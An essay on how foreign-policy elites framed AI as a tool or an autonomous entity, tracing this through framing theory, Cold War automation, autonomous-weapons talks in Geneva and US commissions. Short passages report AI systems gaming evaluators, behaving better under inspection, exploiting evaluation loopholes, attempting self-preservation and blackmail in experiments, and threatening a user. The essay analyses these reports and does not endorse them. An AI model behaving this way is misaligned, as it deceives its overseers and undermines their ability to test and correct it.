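# How foreign-policy elites framed AI as a tool or an entity

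## What it means to call AI a tool or an entity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people normally need intelligence, such as writing, planning or picking out a target in a photograph. Since the 1950s, foreign-policy makers and their advisers have described it in two main ways. Some treat it as a tool that makes a state stronger, as steel and radar once did. Others treat it as an entity, meaning a new kind of actor or something that may become one, and worry that it will do things no state wants, not even the state that built it. A government that sees AI as a tool will usually want more of it than its rivals have, while one that sees it as an actor has to ask whether having more of it is the danger.

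### Elites and framings

The foreign-policy elite consists of heads of government, diplomats, defence and intelligence officials, members of official commissions, and the strategists and think-tank authors who advise them. Its boundaries are unclear, but Saunders (2022) gives a workable test in *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*: a person belongs if they have relevant expertise or hold a post that controls significant foreign-policy resources. By that test, the head of an AI company normally belongs only to the business elite, but joins the foreign-policy elite if appointed to a national security commission. Saunders's review concentrates on democracies, so the test needs some adapting for China. She also warns that the same person may behave differently in different posts, and that elites often fail to get the foreign policy they want even when they have strong preferences.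 A minister's speech is therefore good evidence of how the minister described AI, but much weaker evidence of what the state later did.

A framing is a description that makes one account of a problem stand out. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which says that a frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In his example, American news during the Cold War presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

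Wording alone can change which option people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the certain option as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but 22 percent did when they described the same option as one in which 400 people will die. What a frame leaves out matters as much as its wording. Entman observes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, elites argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone influential argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

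But he cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. Research on securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat to make exceptional measures seem justified, has the same problem.

### From electricity to rival

In the tool framing, AI is an instrument, and the danger depends on who has it, how they use it, and whether it malfunctions. In the entity framing, AI is or may become an actor whose own behaviour governments must deal with, regardless of who built it. Most official language falls between the two.

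The mildest framing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes many sectors at once, as electricity did. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces the quite different rules that followed from this and similar comparisons, all of which frame AI as a tool. The electricity comparison led to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by where people apply them, on the theory that risk depends on use. Comparisons with critical infrastructure led to proposals for testing and certification like those for nuclear plants and aircraft. Talk of a new industrial revolution accompanied industrial policy, such as the American CHIPS and Science Act and China's national AI plan.

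To call AI a weapon is still to call it a tool, but a more dangerous one that an enemy may get or one's own side may have an accident with. The description fits less well once the weapon selects its own targets. "Partner" and "rival" are closer to calling AI an entity, since a partner or rival has a role of its own. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, covered the range from tool to entity in the phrase "a tool, a partner, or a rival".

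The word "rival" needs careful reading, because in foreign policy the rival is usually another country rather than AI. Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues quote. His remark fits the tool framing, because the rivals are states and AI is what they are competing for.

### Five questions for classing a text

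Five questions, adapted from Entman's functions, sort most texts.

| Question | Tool framing | Entity framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the subject of the verbs? | States, firms and soldiers, who build, deploy and win | AI systems, which decide, deceive or escape |
| Who or what is the danger? | An adversary, a criminal, a careless operator | The system, including one's own |
| What counts as failure? | Falling behind, misuse, breakdown | People can no longer direct or stop the system |
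| Which precedent does the speaker cite? | Electricity, an arms race, an industrial revolution | A new species, a foreign population, a mind unlike ours |
| Which remedy follows? | Investment, export controls, product testing, rules on use | Alignment research, limits on capability, agreements that include rivals |

Two British headlines from 2026 illustrate these questions, and both frame AI almost entirely as a tool. In April the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), a press release on a speech by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. The subject is Britain, the danger is a "fractured world" in which Britain depends on others, and failure would mean having no leverage. The headline offers no precedent. Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national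 security* mentions a remedy, a national plan for AI hardware to secure Britain's capability in chips.

In November the Prime Minister's Office used a headline with the words "humans must remain in control of AI". No foreign adversary appears in it, and again there is no precedent. Failure would be the loss of human control, by anybody, and the remedy is a "line in the sand", a limit that would have to hold for everyone. The headline treats AI as an entity even though its grammatical subject is "humans", so the question about verbs alone would have misclassified it. "Control" in the April headline meant a nation's hold over a resource, but in November it meant people's hold over a machine.

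Many texts do not fit clearly into either category. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asked in the Commons about the dangers of AI, replied that it "poses risks to our national security" but could also be "the source of solutions to keeping us safer". AI is the subject of both statements, but Burnham did not specify whether the risk comes from the systems or from the people who use them. When the answers to such questions conflict or are missing, the proposed remedy is probably the best guide, because it is the part that requires a government to spend money or give something up.

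### Alignment, misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that people use AI for bad ends, such as when a gang writes malware with it or a government uses it to plan an attack. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, is the fullest official treatment of these terms. It is only partly official, because the nations at the AI summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the report series but independent experts had full discretion over its content. The report describes two ways a system can end up misaligned even though nobody intends harm and no part is broken. Developers may give it a goal that is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, researchers gave systems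 feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming more accurate. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Bengio and colleagues set a higher bar for loss of control. Regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, and three conditions must hold: the system is able to undermine human control, it has a tendency to do so, and its deployment gives it the access and opportunity. They call this active loss of control and distinguish it from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

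A government that sees AI as a tool tends to treat alignment as a matter of reliability. A missile that veers off course is a serious problem, but one for engineers, who test the missile, find the fault and fix it. The national security concern is who owns the missiles, and faults in an enemy's missiles are, if anything, an advantage.

Under the entity framing, this reasoning fails in two places, one of which is testing. An AI system, unlike a missile, might behave better when an inspector is watching, and the inspector could then learn little from a good result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research needs, treats such behaviour as a practical difficulty for safety testing. Systems that find loopholes in their evaluations are now a leading concern among evaluation developers. In controlled experiments, under specific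 circumstances, systems have also attempted self-preservation and blackmail.

The two framings also differ on the danger from a rival's misaligned AI. If a misaligned system can act on its own, a rival's failure to align its AI endangers everybody, including the rival, even if the rival has no hostile plans. Alignment then becomes a security problem in itself and gives adversaries a reason to talk. A defender of the tool framing can answer that reactor accidents cross borders too, and that states cooperate on reactor safety without supposing that reactors have aims. The objection is fair, and it shows that the tool framing need not reduce alignment to reliability, though it tends to. But an AI system, unlike a reactor, may get better at hiding its faults as engineers make it more powerful.

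Official documents often treat AI as both a tool and an entity. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, lists three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control among the malfunctions, beside reliability. "Malfunction" is a word for tools, but the survey's chapter on loss of control describes systems that would use sophisticated means to undermine oversight, which is not what people normally call a malfunction. The *Singapore Consensus* separates the two readings more clearly, placing specification and verification under trustworthy and reliable systems and giving control its own chapter.

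The terms are also loosely defined, despite their frequent use. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, a policy practitioner calls that term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it already covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write about the subject at length seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can cause the loss. The definition therefore applies whether AI is framed as a tool or as an entity. If an automated system wrecks a country's food supply, the country has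 lost control in the sense that its citizens care about, and it matters little whether the system had aims.

### Is the distinction sound?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the tool framing is a mistake. On The Daily Show, he said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on the institute's website in August 2025. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, and that machines currently cannot. It also argues that calling machines agents takes agency away from people and gives it to the machines, or more accurately to those who design and control them. Margaryan objects to "collaborator" for the same reason.

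Harari held to his view in January 2026, when he told an audience at Davos that AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" what to cut, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He compared AI systems to millions of immigrants who need no visas and are likely to be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States. This comparison weakens his case that AI is more than a tool, because an AI system that faithfully serves a foreign government is that government's instrument. A strategist who had never considered machine agency would worry about it just as much. Harari also said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which is a stronger claim than his argument needs.

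Margaryan's test and the security argument largely concern different questions. Her test is about what goes on inside an agent, while the security argument depends only on behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define deception, planning and the evasion of oversight purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness. Even if Margaryan is right about intention, a defence ministry would have to plan for a system that evades its monitors. Her point about responsibility still holds, because blaming the AI is convenient for whoever deployed it.

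Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by treating some AI systems as a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. They insist that the claim is functional and implies no personhood. Their precedent is the corporation, which courts and governments came to treat as an actor for practical reasons, not because anyone believed it had a soul. They count an entity as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud-detection system meets these criteria, but a market does not, because it has no bounded operations and takes no decisions.

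The criterion seems too broad, since a traffic light meets all three conditions. The article lists further qualities, such as opacity even to the designers, that would exclude the traffic light but not the fraud detector, which may be doing exactly what the bank wants. So the theory is more about power than misalignment, and its remedy is a system of checks and balances among the four actors. The theory also assumes liberal democracies with market economies, which limits its use in dealings between Washington and Beijing.

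*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a position closer to defence practice. It treats agency as arising from the relations between a system, the people around it and their institutions. The brief ties each view of agency to a remedy. Those who locate agency in the model will test and align the model, those who locate it in a machine's interactions with its surroundings will run field trials, and those who locate it in the organisation will look at procurement, doctrine and accountability. CSIS prefers the last view for military use, and gives the example of a headquarters that buys a simple planning assistant and later finds that its officers debate less and that nobody is sure who is responsible for a bad plan.

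An AI system can be a tool in law and still act in ways nobody chose. The EU's AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law, and under such rules a chatbot is a product that a company places on the market. Yet an early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", an output that, as Bengio and colleagues note, no one intended. The law can hold the company responsible for that message, but legal status does not help a government predict how the same kind of system will behave with access to a power grid.

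## Machines in the chain of command, from the 1950s to the weapons talks of 2026

Armed forces faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, because bombers and missiles left people little time to think. In 1958 the US Air Force began to run its air defences through SAGE, a network of large computers that merged radar reports and guided interceptors towards their targets. Officers still gave the order to fire, but they depended on a machine to know where the enemy was, which raised the question of how much more of the decision the machine might take over.

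### Wiener, Kahn and the Dead Hand

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. Wiener reasoned that a learning machine will find strategies its makers did not foresee, and that because it works so much faster than they do, they may not understand what it is doing until it is too late to interfere. If so, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. He warned that if generals train a machine on war games whose scoring differs from what the country wants, it may win on points even if the country does not survive. Bengio and colleagues describe the same fault in systems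 whose developers give them an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, arguing that it has no will and that its output comes only from what people have put into it. The exchange anticipates much of the later dispute between the tool and entity framings, but Samuel's reply misses Wiener's argument that a machine without a will could still be dangerous if it had a badly chosen goal and acted too fast for people to interrupt.

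Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined a Doomsday Machine that could destroy all human life. Its builders would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn supposed it would cost $10 billion. The device had merits as a deterrent, since no enemy could hope that the Americans would lose their nerve. He rejected it anyway, because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people too automatically. This problem is hard to engineer away, because the machine deters by being unstoppable. It has no aims and learns nothing, so it is purely a tool, but people can still lose control of it if they build it that way.

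The Soviet Union later built a partial version. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet forces tested a system named Perimeter in November 1984 and put it on duty early the next year. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check its link to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the link had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers.

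Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a safety measure, arguing that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait instead of launching at once for fear of dying first. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few former insiders like him, and some accounts describe a system that needed no officers at all. If Hoffman is right, the officers were a real but weak check, because their superiors would probably be dead and nearly everything they knew about the war would come from the sensors whose finding they were there to confirm.

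### Strategic Computing and its critics

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, published a plan called *Strategic Computing*. It proposed to spend $600 million over five years, and the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the eventual total at about $1 billion over a decade. Each service would get a demonstration. The Army's was a vehicle that would drive itself across country, the Air Force's a "pilot's associate" to help a fighter pilot under stress, and the Navy's a battle management system to advise the commander of an aircraft carrier group. The plan went further on defence against nuclear missiles, where events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems".

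DARPA proposed AI as a solution to the speed and confusion of modern war. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group worried about the military's dependence on computers. They argued that computers do worst in confusion because a program can handle only the circumstances its designers anticipated. They added that nobody could test a system for nuclear battle under real conditions, so leaders would have to trust it without ever having seen it do its job.

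These critics treated AI as a tool, arguing that the machines were unreliable and their owners overconfident. At first, events supported them. The Army's vehicle learned to follow roads, but only slowly, and DARPA had dropped it by the end of the decade. The objection about unforeseen circumstances has weakened since then, because learning systems now handle many situations that nobody programmed them for. The objection about testing has held up better, because it applies to capable machines too.

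### How the weapons debate settled on tools

On 19 November 2012, campaigners at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first national policy on such weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The Pentagon kept those words when it revised the directive in January 2023.

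The directive calls for "judgment" rather than "control", and a commander can exercise judgment in deciding when and where to release a weapon that will later choose its own targets. Many people have nonetheless mistaken this for a promise to keep a human in the loop. Nobody defined what level of judgment is "appropriate". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as weapons that defend a ship or base against a barrage too fast for its crew to handle. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The danger the directive addresses throughout is a failure that leads to an "unintended engagement", and the causes it lists range from human error and coding mistakes to jamming and enemy cyberattack.

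Diplomats in Geneva had meanwhile taken up lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. After some informal meetings, in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, as dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records.

Early on, some governments defined the weapons in terms close to the entity framing. British military doctrine in 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand higher-level intent. China's 2018 position paper listed among the basic characteristics of such weapons that people cannot terminate the device once it has started, and that it learns and expands its capabilities in ways that exceed human expectations. No weapon in service met these definitions, so a ban based on them would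 have restricted armies very little, however cautious they sound. Anyone who wanted rules for weapons that armies were buying had reason to prefer a plain functional definition like the American one. By December 2025 the experts' own draft contained such a definition, and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. The people who most feared the weapons thus helped the tool framing prevail in Geneva. Although they spoke of "killer robots" in public, their legal case was about commanders, manufacturers and states.

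The parties to the convention had endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, two of which explicitly frame the technology as a tool. Under the first, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the second, governments should not anthropomorphize these technologies when making policy.

The principles are not binding, but they are useful to lawyers. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and an officer who releases an autonomous weapon cannot plead that the weapon made the choice. The rule against anthropomorphizing supports this for the same reason Margaryan gives against the word "agent". Saying that a weapon "decided" to hit a hospital makes it easier to excuse whoever sent it. The rolling text went further and specified that the laws of war place duties on states, parties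 to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

The principles rule out blaming the machine but don't explain how to determine which person is guilty. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a machine's behaviour was truly unpredictable, it might be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander. The principles also offer little guidance to an engineer whose system has learned something nobody intended. Describing only the system's behaviour would not break the rule against anthropomorphizing, but in practice the rule probably discourages discussion of the subject.

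### Declarations, summits and nuclear weapons

Since 2023 governments have mostly turned to voluntary statements. In February of that year the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed the version that followed in November, but China and Russia did not. The endorsing states agreed to review new systems for legality, train their users, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The declaration treats this last measure as an ordinary engineering safeguard, even though it concerns the machine's own conduct.

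The February version also committed states to keeping human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States left this commitment out of the November version.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the call to action at The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint that restored the nuclear commitment, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Support may have fallen because the texts were becoming more specific or because the American government had changed, and the two causes are hard to separate.

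In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The statement does not define control or provide a means of verification. Both presidents probably gave up little by agreeing to it, as there is no public evidence that either intended to let a computer make the decision. The statement works as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes misunderstanding less likely without limiting what anybody can build. Both governments mentioned human control again in their statements of 2026.

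### Geneva in 2026

The experts in Geneva, chaired from 2024 by the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, had been trying for something firmer. The draft of December 2025 went well beyond the guiding principles. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It also prohibited the use of any such weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as the law requires. In September 2025 Brazil had told the group that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of an earlier version. A year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the figure above 70.

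The draft shrank in the last week of negotiations. In the machine transcript for 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), In den Bosch explains why he removed a whole paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day.

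Reactions to the report differed sharply. At the following week's preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and pointed out that they still require control and human judgment. Austria's delegate regretted "important paragraphs deleted" and a few delegations' late changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

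The review conference in November was supposed to decide on that. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to one. But every decision needed consensus. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and delegates had to carry on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

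*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the wording changed during the final night, though Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

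This was a defeat for the treaty's supporters, but the word "elaborate" was already in the mandate that governments agreed in 2021, which asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022). Five years later they are to elaborate an instrument, which is slightly more definite. That helps to explain why the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, could speak of a "significant achievement", as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

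The choice between tool and entity explains very little of this outcome. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate described human control as an important element in complying with the law and said that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control. Both treated the weapon as an instrument for which a person is responsible. They disagreed over whether other countries may hold a state to a common standard, and the states that expect to build the best autonomous weapons have the most to lose from one. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in August.

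### What human control assumes

"Human control" appeals to nearly everybody because it seems to address the concerns behind both framings. People who see AI as a tool want somebody to be accountable, and people who see it as an entity don't want it to act on its own. The phrase assigns responsibility fairly well, but a person formally in control can prevent a disaster only if they understand what the system is doing and can stop it in time.

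Experience with much simpler machines is mixed. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, received a computer warning of five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. He had several minutes to decide and a reason for doubt that did not come from the machine. The crews of American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 had only seconds and had been trained to trust the system. They shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied airmen. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the account. If the report is accurate, humans approved every strike but contributed almost nothing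 to the decisions.

The drafters in Geneva knew about this weakness, which psychologists call automation bias, and in the December 2025 text they asked states to reduce it "as much as possible". They also asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". In September the chair told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the new wording would ensure only that the weapon can be understood. Under that wording, a commander could satisfy the requirement without understanding the weapon. Even this weaker requirement may become hard to meet. Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, argues that AI systems are getting harder to understand just as armies use them more for targeting.

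One reason to make a drone autonomous is that the enemy jams its radio link, but a jammed drone also cannot receive an order to stop. The December text allowed for self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms instead, which help only in situations the designers foresaw. The same text came closest to the entity framing in a clause that addresses a concern like Wiener's. Under that clause, a weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including by learning as it operates.

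Supporters of a treaty have a good reply to this. They want to forbid the weapons that people cannot control, and do not assume that people can control them all. In a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, the ICRC (2026) said that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". On this view, the treaty would prohibit weapons with unforeseeable effects and allow a weapon only if people can control it. This seems right for a drone that homes in on tanks, because engineers can test it and trust the result. The reply is weaker for a system that may behave differently under inspection.

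Such a system may not count as a weapon, because the Geneva definition covers machines that engage targets without a human intervening, not those that only recommend. It leaves out Lavender, and would leave out a general AI model that plans an operation for a headquarters. The nuclear commitments have a similar gap. The American wording of February 2023 extended to actions critical to "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision. A president who personally ordered a launch based on a warning that software had assembled and ranked would fully comply with the Lima statement.

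## AI as a source of national power, 2014 to 2021

While diplomats in Geneva discussed what armies may do with AI, officials in Washington were looking for ways to get more of it. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US secretary of defence, announced a search for technology that would keep American forces ahead of China's and Russia's. His deputy, Robert Work, led the effort, which became known as the Third Offset. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technical advantage that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. The first offset, in the 1950s, was nuclear weapons, which the United States relied on to balance the larger Soviet army. The second, from the 1970s, was a combination of guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft. By 2014 China and Russia had guided weapons too, and Work thought the next advantage would come from AI and autonomy.

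In a December 2015 speech, Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, called for machines that find warning signs in masses of data, software that helps commanders decide, equipment that assists individual soldiers, crewed and uncrewed craft that fight together, and weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their communication links. He liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. He took it as evidence that people and machines together would beat either alone. In chess that held for only a few years, because programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little.

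Work said in March 2016 that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and would delegate decisions only when events move too fast for humans to react, as in electronic warfare. But he added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. On this reasoning, how much an army delegates to machines depends partly on what its adversary does, not only on how well the machines perform. In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video for people and vehicles.

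### The bomb, the engine and the ruler of the world

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had written at the request of Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence. The paper examined how the US government had handled four earlier fields that changed military power: nuclear weapons, aircraft, cyber operations and biotechnology. Allen and Chan judged that AI would matter about as much, because it would affect military strength, intelligence and the economy together. They concluded, among other things, that governments can manage an arms race even when they cannot avoid it. Because they also concluded that safety needs formal goals and a budget, they urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up organisations devoted to AI safety, and DARPA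 to fund research on fail-safe methods.

The four precedents imply different forecasts. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce and which inspectors can count, but anyone can copy software once somebody has written it. A government that compares AI to the bomb will expect a few owners to stay ahead for a long time, while one that compares it to hacking will expect dozens of states and many criminals to catch up.

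On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". American officials and commentators quoted the line for years, usually without the rest of his remarks. He had also warned of threats that are hard to predict, said he did not want anyone to monopolise AI, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Russia was far from leading in AI, so the promise committed it to little. Together with China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the quoted line helped establish the idea that the great powers were in a race that someone would win.

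In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI was more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. He called it "an enabler, a general-purpose technology with a multitude of applications". An engine helps win battles only once an army puts it in a tank and learns to use the tank. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with them. Horowitz therefore expected the balance of power to depend on how well armed forces reorganise themselves and on where the useful systems come from. He expected latecomers to catch up quickly if commercial firms lead, because their techniques spread, but the richest states to keep their advantage for longer if the important systems come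 out of secret military research.

The enabler argument is still in use. *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* (Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek, 2026) quotes Horowitz's sentence and adds that AI "is not actually a weapon", in a discussion of Maven's successor, which has reportedly used the AI model Claude to produce thousands of targeting recommendations in the war with Iran. The claim is consistent with that use, because the same model also drafts letters, and what an army does with it depends on the army. The enabler argument covers who adopts AI and how well, but not what happens if the system does something its owner did not want. In 1960 Wiener worried that a machine would pursue a badly chosen goal, which an engine cannot do even when it breaks down.

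### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the law required the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for US security and defence needs. The commission also had to consider military risks, ethics and international cooperation, but its mandate emphasised advancing AI, so it was unlikely to conclude that the country should slow down.

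Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the Defense and Commerce departments chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Work as his deputy and Matheny among the members. Others came from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as VentureBeat noted. Those four companies sell cloud computing, and the commission went on to recommend that the government pay for much more of it. Few of the commissioners stood to lose from that advice, though this does not make it wrong. The preface stresses the commission's openness and cites five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation. The commission opened those sessions after a privacy group, EPIC, sued it and a federal judge ruled in June 2020 that the law on advisory committees applied.

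In their interim report of November 2019, quoted by Breaking Defense (2019), the members of the National Security Commission on AI called adopting AI for defence "an urgent national imperative". They said they were not glorifying war with AI, but that people nearly always use new technology "for the pursuit of power", and that America's rivals had already made their choices. They approved the final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report ran to more than 700 pages, which FedScoop summarised in the headline *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*.

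### Edison's electricity

The summary that opens NSCAI's *Final Report* first rejects historical precedents for AI. The commissioners write that AI is not like a stealth bomber, that the race for it is not like the race to the moon, and that it "is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". In the next sentence, however, they say that Thomas Edison's description of electricity encapsulates the future of AI. Edison called electricity a "field of fields" that "holds the secrets which will reorganize the life of the world".

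The commissioners thus deny the comparison with electricity and then rely on it. They were more straightforward in the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), where they call AI "a very different kind of general purpose technology" and say the country is at a juncture similar to Edison's, crediting the comparison to the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The summary's denial makes AI sound unprecedented, while Edison's words invoke only the grandeur of electricity. The commissioners leave out a duller history that fits poorly in a report on winning a race. Countries gained from electricity by wiring factories and homes over several decades, and it mattered less who had invented the light bulb.

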